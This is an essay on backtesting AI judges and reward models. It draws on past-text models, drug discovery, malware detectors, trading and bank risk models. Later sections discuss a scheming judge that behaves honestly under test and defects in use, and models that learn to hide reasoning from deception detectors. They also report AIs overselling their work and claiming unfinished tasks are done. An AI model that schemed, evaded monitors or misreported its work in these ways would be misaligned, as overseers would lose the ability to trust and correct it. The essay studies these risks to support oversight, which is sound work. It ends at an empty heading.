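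A larger problem for a supervisor is that the estimate covers only kinds of cases that could have appeared in the sample but happened not to. No sample of questions from early 2019, however large, would have contained one about COVID-19. The company can look for this problem by comparing the estimate with later cases. If cases from January to June give an estimate of 2%, but 5% of July's cases are of kinds absent from those months, new kinds are probably arriving. The company can detect the change this way only after it has begun.

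### Rules that agree until a certain date

The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed with an example that two rules can fit all past observations and still predict different futures. Norton (2004) sets out Goodman's definitions in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*. An object is "grue" if it is examined before a future date $t$ and is green, or if it is not examined before $t$ and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. If all emeralds are green, those first examined after $t$ will be green, but if all emeralds are grue, those will be blue, without any emerald having to change colour.

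"Grue" is an artificial word with a date in its definition, but the form of a definition does not show which rule to extend. Goodman demonstrates this with a second word, "bleen", which applies to objects that are blue if examined before $t$ and green otherwise. Someone who had learned "grue" and "bleen" first would need a date to define "green", as grue if examined before $t$ and bleen otherwise.

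The judge of safety plans might always prefer the plan that would prevent more harm. Or it might do so only for types of system that existed before 2027, and prefer the longer plan for newer types. Labels for systems that existed before 2027 fit both rules equally well, however many the company collects. A time split can rule out rules whose verdicts change between the judge's cutoff and the end of the test, but not rules whose verdicts change later.

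A judge can have this problem even if its rule doesn't involve a date. For example, it may have learned to prefer whichever plan gives more detail about shutting the system down. That preference could match the specialists' choices on nearly every plan for a single chatbot, yet favour the worse plan for agents that can restart one another.

Norton argues that Goodman's example adds little to the older problem that any pattern can continue in several ways. Other facts usually distinguish green from grue, and people can use them when they generalise. But the older problem alone causes trouble for a judge, because someone still has to supply the facts that favour one rule over another.

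One reply is to prefer the simpler rule, but that rule may be the wrong one, since "prefer the longer plan" is simpler than "prefer the safer plan". Norton discusses a similar reply, which gives "all emeralds are grue" a much lower probability at the start. Initial odds of 99 to 1 in favour of green remain 99 to 1 after a thousand green emeralds, because both hypotheses predicted every one, so the preference for green comes entirely from the starting odds. To justify such odds for a supervisor, the developer would need evidence about which rules training tends to produce. It could train many judges on labels that fit two rules, then test them on cases where the rules disagree.

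Goodman's own reply was that people have used "green" successfully in many past predictions and "grue" in none, a difference he called entrenchment. Norton describes a related suggestion by Quine, that people should generalise only with natural kinds, the categories that science relies on. A supervisor would then have to judge by criteria with a long record of success, such as whether somebody has tested each safeguard separately. The developer would also need to show that the supervisor uses those criteria, since its written reasons may not determine its verdict. And criteria that have worked well for single systems may work badly for groups of agents.

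Norton favours an appeal to known facts about the subject. Gems of the same type generally share their physical properties, including colour, so a sample of green emeralds is good evidence about the rest. For a supervisor, the equivalent would be knowing how it reaches its verdicts and why the same process should work on the new case. A program that checks formal proofs line by line meets this requirement, because a proof of a new theorem must follow the same rules of inference. Nobody has this knowledge about a language model grading safety plans. Even partial knowledge would need its own evidence, just as the fact about gems depends on gemology and chemistry. This is still the most promising reply, because knowing how the supervisor works could give a reason to expect success or failure before any cases of the new kind exist.

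### A split just before a known surprise

A past surprise is the best available substitute for a future one. The tester chooses a kind of case that was once new and tests a judge whose training ended just before it appeared.

Suppose a judge has a cutoff of November 2019. The tester collects two sets of pairs from spring 2020, one about the pandemic and one about ordinary subjects, and labels them according to what specialists later established. The judge gets 83% of the ordinary pairs right and 71% of the pandemic pairs, a drop of 12 points. A reference judge, trained partly on pandemic pairs, gets 83% and 80%. The pandemic pairs were therefore about three points harder for any judge, and unfamiliarity accounts for the other nine points of the first judge's drop.

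This requires a model trained on nothing about the pandemic. In his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, the AI safety researcher Owain Evans proposes training large models only on text from before a chosen date. One of his examples is a model trained on data up to 2019 and tested on events up to 2024. Its training data would contain nothing about the pandemic, the wars or the economic shocks of those years. Besides asking whether such a model could have predicted a pandemic, Evans suggests giving it the evidence as it accumulated and testing whether it could predict what would happen next, since human forecasters often got this wrong in the first year.

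Evans proposes this for forecasting and scientific invention, but a tester could do the same with a judge. Each month, the judge would receive the reports available by then and compare two assessments of what to do. The tester could then see whether the judge's accuracy recovers as people learn more. This is closer than a test from memory to how a company would use a judge, since the company can also give it new documents.

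Cost is the main obstacle. Evans estimates that a modern model might need 50 trillion words of text and over $200 million to train. To reduce the cost, he suggests training one model on data up to a date such as 2021 and then making two copies. One copy would make more passes over the old data, while the other would learn from newer data. Developers would then have an old model and a current one that share most of their training, though Evans thinks this might make the models slightly worse. He also suggests using a language model to paraphrase old documents to provide more training text. A current model might add modern knowledge, so a weaker model trained only on old text could do the paraphrasing instead.

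### What models trained on old text have shown

The largest experiment of this kind so far is talkie, the 13-billion-parameter model whose training text was meant to end in 1930. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues reported how surprising it found nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day". They measured surprise in bits per byte:

$$\text{surprise} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{text})}{\text{length of the text in bytes}}$$

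where $P(\text{text})$ is the probability that the model gives to the description. The less likely the model finds the text, the higher the figure. Average surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) separately found a similar rise with an earlier cutoff. In *A Language Model from 1913*, they trained a model with 7.24 billion parameters on English text from 1700 to 1913. They tested it and other models trained on old text using 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. Surprise rose for events after these models' cutoffs but stayed comparatively flat for Llama-3.1-8B, a modern model, so it is unlikely that descriptions of later events are simply harder for any model to predict. The modern model had probably been trained on text about the events, perhaps the same timelines, so the difference reflects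 missing knowledge and does not measure how well the models trained on old text would reason about those events.

Levine and colleagues also tested whether models trained on text from before 1931 could learn to write programs in Python, a language that appeared decades later. They gave the models a few example programs and 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than similar models trained on web text, though larger ones did slightly better. All their correct solutions were one-line programs or small changes to an example. In one case, the example program encoded a message by shifting every letter forward five places, and talkie had to write a program to decode it. Talkie correctly changed a plus sign to a minus sign, and the developers suggest that it may have some understanding of inverse functions.

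This is modest evidence that a model can do something useful with a new kind of task when it has examples. But a problem counted as solved if one of 100 attempts succeeded, and a test program identified the correct solutions. A judge usually gives one verdict, and nobody can check it automatically if the standard is unclear. People who can give the judge labelled examples of a new kind of case have also done some of the work of understanding it.

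### How well past surprises represent future ones

Surprise at a text is different from a mistake in judging it. In The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*, a user asked talkie whether there would be a second world war. It answered that this was unlikely because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but it also warned of possible conflict between China and Japan. To test talkie's judgment on such questions, someone would need to give it competing assessments of the risk of war and see which it preferred. It might be surprised by both and still choose the better one, or find the worse one more familiar and choose that.

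Descriptions of events contain many ordinary words that a model can predict whatever the date, which limits how far average surprise can rise. The levelling off therefore doesn't show that talkie would judge events of 2000 as well as those of 1965. Levine and colleagues hope to use their old models as judges when they train later versions. Comparing these judges' verdicts with people's labels on later events would measure accuracy directly.

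Leakage, which affected talkie, is still a problem. Evans adds that people choose which old documents to keep based on what they care about now, so an archive may contain unusually many early signs of events that later became important. Paleka and colleagues warn that user preferences collected after pretraining can also reveal a little about the future. All of this would tend to make the loss from a surprise look too small.

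The old models are also much weaker than current judges. On a set of difficult school science questions, where guessing would score about 25%, talkie scored 35.6% and the 1913 model 27.9%, according to Luo and colleagues. Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third the size of talkie, scored 51.6%. Some of the questions are unfair to a model from 1930, but Levine and colleagues found that removing such questions only halved the gap between talkie and a modern model of the same design. According to the documentation for talkie-lm, the project's software, the two models' training texts also differ in subject matter as well as date. Poor transcription of old books also makes learning less efficient.

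Models with more recent cutoffs, such as the yearly ones that He and colleagues trained, are smaller still. Larger models might handle surprises better, but *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models trained on Polish text from before 1918, cites 2021 research in which greater size alone did not stop models from doing worse on later text. It is therefore uncertain how much accuracy a current judge would lose.

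There are also very few past surprises to test. A tester might use five, including the pandemic and the 2008 financial crisis, when many banks' risk models failed. Even if the next surprise were exchangeable with these five, it would have a one in six chance of causing a larger loss than any of them. More pairs about the pandemic would not help, because they would still concern a single event.

The choice of surprises adds another bias. Testers can label pandemic pairs because specialists later worked out many of the right answers. They cannot use an event that nobody ever understood well enough to say which assessment was better. Luo and colleagues had a similar difficulty in a separate test of whether models could recall events, where they kept only the 1,744 of 2,148 candidate questions that a current Gemini model answered correctly. This is a reasonable way to get clear questions about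 known events, but selecting surprises the same way would remove those that are still hard to understand.

A tester can reduce this bias by choosing surprises by a rule fixed in advance, such as including every event that changed experts' forecasts by more than a certain amount. Specialists should then try to label every sampled pair, even those they disagree about. If they can't settle 30 pairs out of 100, the tester should report those 30 along with the judge's accuracy on the other 70, because a future situation may consist mostly of cases like the unresolved ones.

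## How backtested models in other fields fared afterwards

Language models can be tested on only a few past surprises, but people in other fields have used predictive models long enough to compare backtests with later results. The problems had a different cause in each of the four fields below.

| Field | What changed later | When people learn the correct outcome | Whether the model's outputs affect later cases |
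|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery | Chemists gradually moved on to new compounds | After a laboratory test | Partly, because predictions guide which compounds chemists make |
| Malware detection | Attackers wrote new malware | Antivirus verdicts settle after about a year | Yes, because attackers try to get past detectors |
| Trading | Markets changed, and luck in the backtest ran out | Every day, but skill takes years to tell from luck | Slightly, if trades move prices |
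| Bank risk models | A financial crisis began | The next day | Possibly, if many banks sell at once |

The last two columns matter most for an AI supervisor. If the correct outcomes become known quickly, people can notice a decline in the model's performance and stop relying on it. If the model's errors change later cases, its performance can decline faster.

### Drug discovery and gradual change

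Chemists use statistical models to predict from a compound's structure how strongly it will act on a biological target. To test a model, they hold back some compounds whose activity they have measured and compare the model's predictions with the measurements. They often measure agreement with $R^2$, which is 1 when the two match perfectly.

Sheridan (2013) compared three ways of choosing the held-back compounds: at random, by date, and by a version of "leave-class-out" selection, which keeps whole groups of similar compounds out of the training data. He checked each against true prospective prediction, in which the model predicts the activity of new compounds. The time split gave an $R^2$ closest to that of prospective prediction. Random selection gave one that was too high, and leave-class-out selection gave one that was too low. Sheridan recommends using time splits in addition to random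 ones.

A likely explanation is that chemists often make many small variations on one compound. A random split puts some variations in the training data and others in the test set, so the model is tested on near copies of its training compounds. Leaving out a whole class removes all close relatives of the test compounds from the training data, although a real project keeps making compounds similar to its earlier ones. A time split preserves the project's actual mix of familiar and new compounds.

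*A decision theoretic approach to model evaluation in computational drug discovery* (2018) also argues that random splits don't accurately estimate a model's true error on small molecules. Underestimating a model's performance does harm too, because chemists may reject a model that would have helped them.

Sheridan's result directly supports time splits because it compares the estimates with later predictions, not just with each other. It also suggests a fallback for a company without dated pairs. Suppose the invented January judge, which scored 86% on a random split, scores 76% on answers from a family of generators that the company left out of training. If judges behave like models in chemistry, the judge's accuracy on later pairs should fall between those figures, as the 81% in December did.

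The judge's accuracy could fall below even the lower figure, 76%, because a generator trained on the judge's scores can learn to make bad answers look good. In chemistry, predictions influence which compounds chemists make next, but molecules don't change in response to a model's scores. Chemists also find out which predictions were wrong when they test the compounds they make, whereas a company whose judge grades essays has no such check unless it pays people to label the essays.

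### Malware detection and opponents who adapt

A malware detector classifies an app as harmful or harmless. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, re-tested detectors for Android apps, a field in which published scores reached 0.99. The scores use the measure $F_1$, which combines precision $P$ (the share of flagged apps that really are malware) and recall $R$ (the share of malware that the detector flags):

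$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose 100 of 1,000 apps are malware, and a detector flags 80 apps, of which 60 are malware. Precision is 75%, recall is 60% and $F_1$ is 0.67.

Pendlebury and colleagues give three rules for a fair test:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. Within each test period, the harmful and harmless apps must come from the same dates.
3. The test must contain about the same share of malware as the detector will meet in use.

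When the second rule is broken, a detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones. If all the malware is older, for example, the detector can mark an app as harmless just because it uses a recent Android function.

The third rule matters because $F_1$ depends heavily on the share of apps that are malware. The detector MaMaDroid got its best published score on a collection with 86% malware. A detector that flagged every app would score 0.92 on that collection, but 0.18 on one with 10% malware. The researchers chose 10% for their tests because estimates of the malware share among Android apps ranged from about 6% to 19%.

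The dataset contained 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. For the fair test, the detectors were trained on the apps from 2014 and tested on those from 2015 and 2016. The table compares this with three unfair tests, all with 10% malware. DREBIN is another published detector.

| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training apps newer than test apps | 0.76 | 0.49 |
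| Harmful and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| All three rules followed | 0.58 | 0.32 |

New malware often belongs to a family of close variants, and a random split is likely to put at least one member of each family in the training data. In real use, whole families are new. The detectors also did better on older apps than on newer ones, and the small language models trained on single years of text showed the same pattern.

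To compare detectors over a whole test period, Pendlebury and colleagues use the area under time (AUT). If $a_k$ is the score in period $k$ and there are $N$ periods,

$$\mathrm{AUT} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}a_1 + a_2 + \cdots + a_{N-1} + \tfrac{1}{2}a_N}{N-1}$$

AUT averages the scores after joining them with straight lines, so the first and last count half as much as the others. Suppose a judge's accuracy in five successive quarters is 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70. With the first and last scores halved, the total is 3.2, and dividing by four gives an AUT of 0.80. A judge that scores 0.80 in every quarter has the same AUT but is ten points more accurate by the end. A company can use AUT to choose a judge that it will keep for the whole period, but it should use the latest scores to decide whether to go on using that judge.

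The detectors' ranking depended on the test. MaMaDroid had the best published score. With a random split and 10% malware, DREBIN and a third detector, based on deep learning, performed about equally well. Over the two later years, the deep-learning detector had the highest AUT, at 0.64, though DREBIN did better in the first few months.

The researchers also measured how much new labels helped. Each month, they added labelled apps to the training data and retrained the detectors. In the two middle rows below, they labelled only the apps that the detector was least certain about.

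| Apps labelled | Number over two years | DREBIN's AUT | MaMaDroid's AUT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labelling 1% of the apps, about 30 a month, gave DREBIN more than half the gain from labelling all of them. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day. A company with few labellers could likewise try labelling the pairs its judge is least certain about. But this would miss the judge's confident errors, such as high scores for the false claim of expert checking in the earlier example.

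A classifier can also withhold uncertain verdicts and leave those apps for people to inspect. This raised DREBIN's AUT to 0.72, with verdicts withheld on 10,283 apps, but lowered MaMaDroid's to 0.28. A judge that can answer "cannot tell" therefore needs a separate test of whether it withholds the right verdicts.

Even with every app labelled, neither detector's AUT reached its random-split score. *TESSERACT* (2024), a longer version of the study, also concludes that detectors may not perform consistently over time even with retraining. The measured gains from retraining may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers used apps old enough for their antivirus verdicts to have settled, which takes about a year. A company retraining every month would have to use earlier, less reliable verdicts.

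All three rules apply to supervisors. If the correct answers in a test come mostly from new generators and the wrong ones from old generators, a judge can do well by recognising the generator. Singh and colleagues avoided this by pairing answers from the same generator. The share of wrong answers matters when a judge approves or rejects single answers, but not when it compares pairs that always contain one right and one wrong answer.

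The size of the fall is much less likely to carry over. Android changed during those years, and the study does not show that attackers were responding to these particular detectors. A reward model gives the generator feedback on every answer, so its accuracy could fall faster than a malware detector's. But unlike the maker of a malware detector, who has no control over the attackers, a developer can stop training the generator when something goes wrong.

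### Trading algorithms and selection

The developer of a trading algorithm can easily test many versions on old prices, so the best backtest is probably partly due to luck, as it is when the best of many judges is picked. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) points out that analysts and academics rarely report how many versions they tried, so investors cannot tell how much to discount the result.

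Later performance suggests that the discount should be large. Alpha Architect (2018), an investment firm, summarises a study of 215 strategies that global investment banks had developed and promoted. The study reports a median deterioration of 73% between the strategies' backtests and their live performance. Banks have little reason to promote a strategy with a poor backtest, so these strategies were probably selected for their good ones. Changes in the markets may also explain some of the deterioration.

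Selection alone could produce a loss of this size if luck is large compared with skill. Suppose that the true abilities of the candidates vary with standard deviation $\sigma_s$, and that their test scores contain random error with standard deviation $\sigma_e$. If both are normally distributed, the share of a candidate's lead over the average that should persist in a new test is

$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

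Traders often judge strategies by the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above a safe investment's, divided by the standard deviation of returns. A four-year backtest measures the yearly ratio with a standard error of about 0.5. If the candidates' true ratios have a standard deviation of 0.25, only 20% of a strategy's lead over the average candidate should persist, even if the markets don't change.

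For judges tested on 400 pairs each, the error in measured accuracy is about two percentage points. If their true accuracies vary by four points, 80% of a lead should persist, which is much more than in the trading example. If all the candidates are the same model with slightly different instructions, their true accuracies may vary by only one point, and just 20% of a lead should persist, as in the trading example. How much to discount a lead therefore depends on how different the candidates are as well as on how many the company tried.

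A company can estimate the discount by following all its candidates after the backtest, including the judges it rejected. Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) did this with 888 trading algorithms in *All that glitters is not gold*, comparing their backtested and later performance. If a company has 20 judges whose true accuracies vary by four points, and tests them all on 400 new pairs, their old and new scores should have a correlation of about 0.8. A much lower correlation would suggest that the judges are more alike than the company thought, or that some are going out of date faster than others. With only 20 judges, the correlation is imprecise, so a slightly lower correlation would mean little.

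Traders see their profits and losses every day, but these are so noisy that it can take years to tell a good strategy from a lucky one. Labels for a judge's verdicts cost more and may arrive later, but a few hundred are enough to detect a large fall in accuracy. So once a company has started using the judge that did best in a backtest, it has less excuse than a trader for still relying on that backtest.

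### Bank risk models and a sudden break

Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of how much a bank could lose on its trading positions. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is $10 million, it should lose more than that on only one trading day in 100. A day with a larger loss is called an exception.

Under the backtesting rule of the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, a bank counts its exceptions over the last 250 trading days, about a year. An accurate model should produce about 2.5. The rule divides the counts into three zones, and Zanders' *Challenges with VaR models in a turbulent market* explains that a bank with more exceptions faces a higher capital requirement. If exceptions are independent, the binomial distribution gives the chance of landing in each zone.

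| Exceptions in 250 days | Chance if the true rate is 1% | Chance if the true rate is 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 89% | 44% |
| 5 to 9 | 11% | 53% |
| 10 or more | under 0.1% | 3% |

A model whose exceptions are twice as frequent as they should be still has a 44% chance of landing in the best zone. A single good year is therefore weak evidence that a model is accurate, even if nothing in the market changes.

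O'Brien and Szerszen (2014), in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, compared the daily value-at-risk (VaR) estimates of five large US banks with their trading results before and after June 2007, when the mortgage market began to collapse. They also built a simple alternative VaR model for each bank from its past results. The table shows the percentage of days on which losses exceeded VaR, which should be 1%.

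| Bank | Bank's model before June 2007 | Bank's model in the crisis | Simple model in the crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 10.0% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| 5 | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.1% |

The crisis rates correspond to 7 to 25 exceptions in 250 days. FX Markets' *VAR exceptions rise in third quarter* reports an equally abrupt rise at UBS, a Swiss bank, which had 16 exceptions in one quarter after none since 1998.

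The earlier good records did not show that the models were accurate. Before the crisis, the US banks' average VaR was roughly twice the loss they actually exceeded on 1% of days. Their trading results also included fees and interest, which VaR ignores, and this income made exceptions rarer. A bank that overstates its risk gets few exceptions even if it can't tell calm days from dangerous ones. A judge that rejects almost every answer can earn a good record in the same way.

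Averaging over the whole period would also have hidden the problem. For all but one bank, the overall exception rate was not significantly different from 1%, because too few exceptions before the crisis offset too many during it. To detect this, O'Brien and Szerszen tested whether exceptions were independent, including whether an exception was more likely on the day after another. Suppose a bank has ten exceptions in 250 days, and four of them come the day after another. The chance of an exception is then 4 in 10 (40%) after an exception and 6 in 239 (2.5%) after an ordinary day. A company could look for runs of errors by its judge in the same way if it keeps the cases in order.

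The banks' models adapted too slowly. Three of the five banks used historical simulation, which applies past market movements to current positions and estimates VaR from the resulting losses. The banks used one to five years of history, about three on average, so in mid-2007 the data probably contained mostly calm days. Trading results became much more volatile early in the crisis, but average VaR rose slowly until late 2008. Historical simulation alone does not explain the worst results, since two of the three banks that used it were among the better performers.

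The simple alternative, known as GARCH, gives more weight to the latest results. It estimates the variance of tomorrow's result from today's estimate and today's surprise:

$$\sigma_{t+1}^2 = b_0 + b_1\sigma_t^2 + b_2\varepsilon_t^2$$

Here $\varepsilon_t$ is the difference between the actual and expected result on day $t$, and the $b$ values are constants fitted to past data. One large loss raises the estimate immediately. Because it updated faster, this model had fewer exceptions in the crisis than four of the five banks' own models, and its exceptions were much less clustered. But its exception rate was still two to three times too high, and it overreacted to single large losses.

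The count of exceptions also doesn't reflect their size. Bank 2's worst loss exceeded its VaR by more than 26 times the standard deviation of its daily results, yet it counted as one exception. Ordinary accuracy has the same limitation, because approving a dangerous answer and approving a clumsy one each count as one error.

Later studies support the main finding but show that the failures were not universal. *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* (2017), the journal version of O'Brien and Szerszeń's study, found that the banks' models became too cautious again after the crisis. Tran and Tran's *Value-at-risk and the global financial crisis* found that seven large international banks also overstated their risk before and after the crisis. During the crisis, some had too many exceptions, while others still overstated their risk. *Market knee-jerks keep VAR models on their toes* reports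 that exceptions at US banks increased again when markets became volatile after late 2021.

O'Brien and Szerszen note that an earlier study of six large US banks, covering 1998 to 2000, found the same combination of excessive caution and clustered exceptions. The cluster followed Russia's debt default in August 1998. A test that included 1998 could have shown that the models adapted slowly, though it could not have predicted a mortgage crisis. This is a reason to include at least one abrupt change in an AI supervisor's backtest, such as the release of a much stronger generator, and to report the results for that period separately.

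Some economists had worried about feedback: if every bank's VaR rose at once, the banks might all sell and push prices down further. The five banks' estimates did rise together in the crisis, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.82, but they rose over months, so O'Brien and Szerszen doubt that this could produce strong feedback. The feedback from a reward model to a generator is much more direct. Judges trained on similar data might also go out of date together, in which case their agreement would be poor evidence that any of them was right.

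The banks also learned each day's correct outcome the next day, an advantage many companies with AI supervisors will lack. Suppose a judge reviews 10,000 software changes a month, and a new generator raises the judge's error rate from 2% to 8%. If labels take three months, the judge will make 1,800 extra errors before the first label from the new period arrives. With next-day labels, it would make about 20 extra errors before the first labels arrived and a few hundred over the following two weeks, by which time the increase would be obvious.

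## Whether a passed backtest justifies relying on the supervisor

Late labels delay the discovery of a decline, but a company that stops labelling may never discover one. If it wants to cite a good backtest as its reason for checking less, it needs an argument with six premises:

1. No information from after the split reached the supervisor.
2. The test labels were right.
3. The changes that the test covered resemble the changes to come.
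4. The curve fitted to past accuracy continues.
5. The supervisor behaves in use as it did under test.
6. Its errors do not cluster where mistakes cost most.

The conclusion is that people may rely on the supervisor with less human checking. If a developer is 90% sure of each of the six premises, and the doubts are independent, the chance that all six are true is $0.9^6$, or about 53%. The supervisor could still be reliable if a premise is false, since a few wrong test labels don't make it a worse judge. But the backtest would then be weaker evidence than it appears.

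### Deferring to AI systems

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses the most extreme form of reduced checking. It uses "deferring" to mean having AI systems do virtually all the work of developing their successors, managing outside risks and making strategic decisions. Under full deference, people trust the AIs with everything and would be in trouble if the AIs were seeking power. Deference can also be partial, as when a company lets a judge approve small software changes but not the release of new models.

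The essay mostly assumes that developers have dealt separately with scheming, in which a model consistently fakes good behaviour while pursuing its own aims. It also sets aside tampered training data, attackers who hijack the model, and models that act differently because they notice a test. These are large exclusions, since Redwood estimates that ruling out scheming alone is most of the difficulty in becoming, say, 95% confident that the AIs would manage the situation reasonably.

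Even with these problems set aside, Redwood Research expects behavioural tests, which observe what a model does, to give decent evidence but not high assurance. Up to hundreds of thousands of copies of the AIs would run for months, doing work that people cannot easily check, and most tests would have to be smaller. Some actions are also too risky or expensive to try out, such as building a smarter AI or urging a government to change its policy. A tester can ask a judge whether such an action is wise, but cannot carry it out just to check the verdict.

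A backtest can still inform the decision, which depends on how the supervisor compares with the alternatives. A judge that is right 80% of the time may be a good replacement for hurried reviewers who are right 75% of the time, but a bad one for specialists who are right 95% of the time. The company should therefore score its human reviewers on the same cases. Redwood argues more generally that developers should compare deference with what they could otherwise do in the time available, and says it is very uncertain how to estimate the chance that deference would go well.

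### Leakage and labels

Nobody can prove that a backtest is free of leakage. Talkie's developers tried hard to keep out later text, but an early version still learned about the New Deal. The company only needs to know, though, that any leakage was too small to matter. To check, it can freeze a judge now and label cases that arise later. If judges of this kind score 81% in a backtest at a lag of eleven months, and the frozen judge scores 80% on live cases at the same lag, leakage probably added little, unless the live cases were easier.

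That comparison takes most of a year. For a quicker source of unseen material, Redwood Research suggests unpublished work by organisations that study risks from AI, such as MIRI and CLR. A tester could check whether an AI reproduces the findings or improves on them. But the collection is small and unusual, and somebody still has to decide which findings were right.

Wrong labels are harder to detect, because the people who wrote them may all share the same mistake. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky raises this problem in the comments on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* He imagines a foundation that underestimates the risk from AI and holds essay contests to find its own errors. Its panel always gives the prize to someone who says the risk is even smaller. An AI trained on the panel's verdicts would learn to reassure the foundation, and it would pass a test marked by the same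 panel. A time split would not help, since the panel's newer labels would contain the same mistake.

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), Josh Clymer proposes grading how well an AI revises its beliefs in response to new evidence, using questions on which the graders have no strong opinions, such as how student loan policies will affect university enrolment rather than whether guns should be legal. The graders then need to recognise good reasoning but do not need to know the answer. As a check, he suggests withholding data from after 2020 and testing whether the AI makes superhuman forecasts and discovers key results in major fields. The forecasts can be scored against what happened, so the graders' opinions do not affect those scores.

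A developer could test the reply on a subject where most experts were once wrong. The developer would train a judge only on verdicts from before the experts changed their minds, then score both the judge and the original graders against what the experts later established. Suppose the graders were right on 55% of 200 disputed pairs. If the judge is right on 70%, it has avoided some of the graders' mistakes. If it is also right on 55%, and is wrong on the same pairs, it has copied their mistakes. Redwood Research recommends a similar comparison, in which developers choose a training method using weak oversight and then check how much worse it scores under a better and more expensive assessment.

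### Future changes and the fitted curve

A backtest on cases from a time when people were still checking answers does not test what happens when those checks are reduced. People who read a generator's answers can correct a fault before it spreads to the next generator. If they stop reading them, the judge's mistakes may enter the training of every later model. Redwood Research assumes that changes that occur naturally over time are unlikely, by themselves, to make good behavioural tests highly misleading, but it expects a massive shift between the tests and full deference.

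The evidence on natural changes is mixed. Singh and colleagues' mathematics judges lost at most about six points of accuracy when the generators were stronger, while the banks' risk models failed abruptly after years with few exceptions. Neither example involved removing human checks.

One response is to test ways of reasoning instead of verdicts on one subject. For example, a judge might start from how often similar plans have succeeded, or give most weight to specialists' arguments. Such approaches are usually hard to compare in people, because those who used them left few predictions. Redwood Research points out that developers could have an AI apply each approach to a past situation, using only the information available then, and record its predictions. They could then prefer the approach that did best across many comparable situations.

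Redwood acknowledges that it may be hard to find situations that resemble the real questions closely enough. A developer could measure how well the results transfer by choosing the best approach in ten fields and testing it in ten others. If the same approach performs best in both groups, that is some reason to expect it to do well in a new field, but past success is weak evidence if the best approach changes from field to field.

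A simpler objection to the fourth premise is that curves that fit the same scores can give very different forecasts. The company can respond by forecasting only as far ahead as its rule has worked for earlier judges. Those judges' scores at long lags are also the best evidence about which curve to use.

### Behaviour under test and in use

A scheming judge could give honest verdicts on every pair in the backtest and a dishonest one on the first case that affected its own aims. Passing the test is then no evidence against scheming. Suppose that the developer thinks there is a 5% chance that the judge is a schemer. An honest judge would pass with a probability of 80%, and a schemer, which tries to look good, with a probability of 95%. After a pass, the chance of scheming is

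$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{0.05 \times 0.95 + 0.95 \times 0.80} \approx 5.9\%$$

so the good result has made scheming slightly more likely.

For less deliberate differences between testing and use, judges have an advantage over AI agents that carry out long projects, because a judge usually sees one pair at a time, in the same format in both settings. The company can pick live cases at random after the judge has given its verdicts, and have people label them without seeing those verdicts. If the judge does as well on these cases as in the backtest, its accuracy probably didn't depend on the test's format.

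Blind labelling does not help if the judge can tell from a case's content whether anyone could check the verdict. One commenter on Clymer's essay argues that an AI could tell original research from work that people know how to evaluate unless developers severely restricted its knowledge, and that such restrictions might make it useless for many kinds of research. Redwood Research suggests giving an AI false beliefs about how people test it, or setting traps where it seems able to get away with cheating. These tests could expose some kinds of bad behaviour, but a capable schemer might recognise them.

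Developers might be able to settle the question with evidence from inside the model if they could reliably detect deceptive reasoning. The commenters on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI?* disagree about how to use such a detector. Training a model until the detector stops flagging it may only teach the model to hide the reasoning. One commenter would use the detector only to reject a model and try another training method, since choosing among methods overfits much less than training directly against the detector. Another replies that this still favours models whose scheming is hard to detect. Both points are reasonable, and how much they matter depends on how many methods the developer tries, because this is the same selection effect as choosing the best of 20 judges.

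Using a supervisor can also change the cases it judges without any deception, as happened when Chen and Pan trained a generator against their frozen verifier. If a judge will be used to train a generator, the fifth premise therefore also needs evidence from generators trained against that judge.

### Errors on the most expensive cases

Two judges with the same accuracy can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose that out of 1,000 cases, 990 are routine and ten are serious, and that an error costs $1,000 in a routine case and $1 million in a serious one. Both judges are right 80% of the time.

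| Judge | Routine errors | Serious errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 198 | 2 | $2.2 million |
| B | 190 | 10 | $10.2 million |

Judge B costs more than four times as much, and a backtest that reported only accuracy would show no difference between them.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* gives some reason to expect errors to cluster in this way. It reports that present systems often oversell their work, leave out problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks and on tasks that a program cannot easily check. It describes AIs doing the work, not grading it, and gives no error rates for judges. But a judge that accepts an AI's account of its own work would make most of its mistakes on those tasks, which are also the ones for which testers have the fewest labels.

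The company can test the serious cases separately and keep people in charge of them until it has enough evidence to rely on the judge. A random sample of 1,000 cases would contain only about ten serious ones, so the company should deliberately collect several hundred and report the judge's accuracy on them alone. It should also weight errors by how much harm they do. These measures help only if the company can tell in advance which cases are serious.

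### From checkable work to uncheckable work

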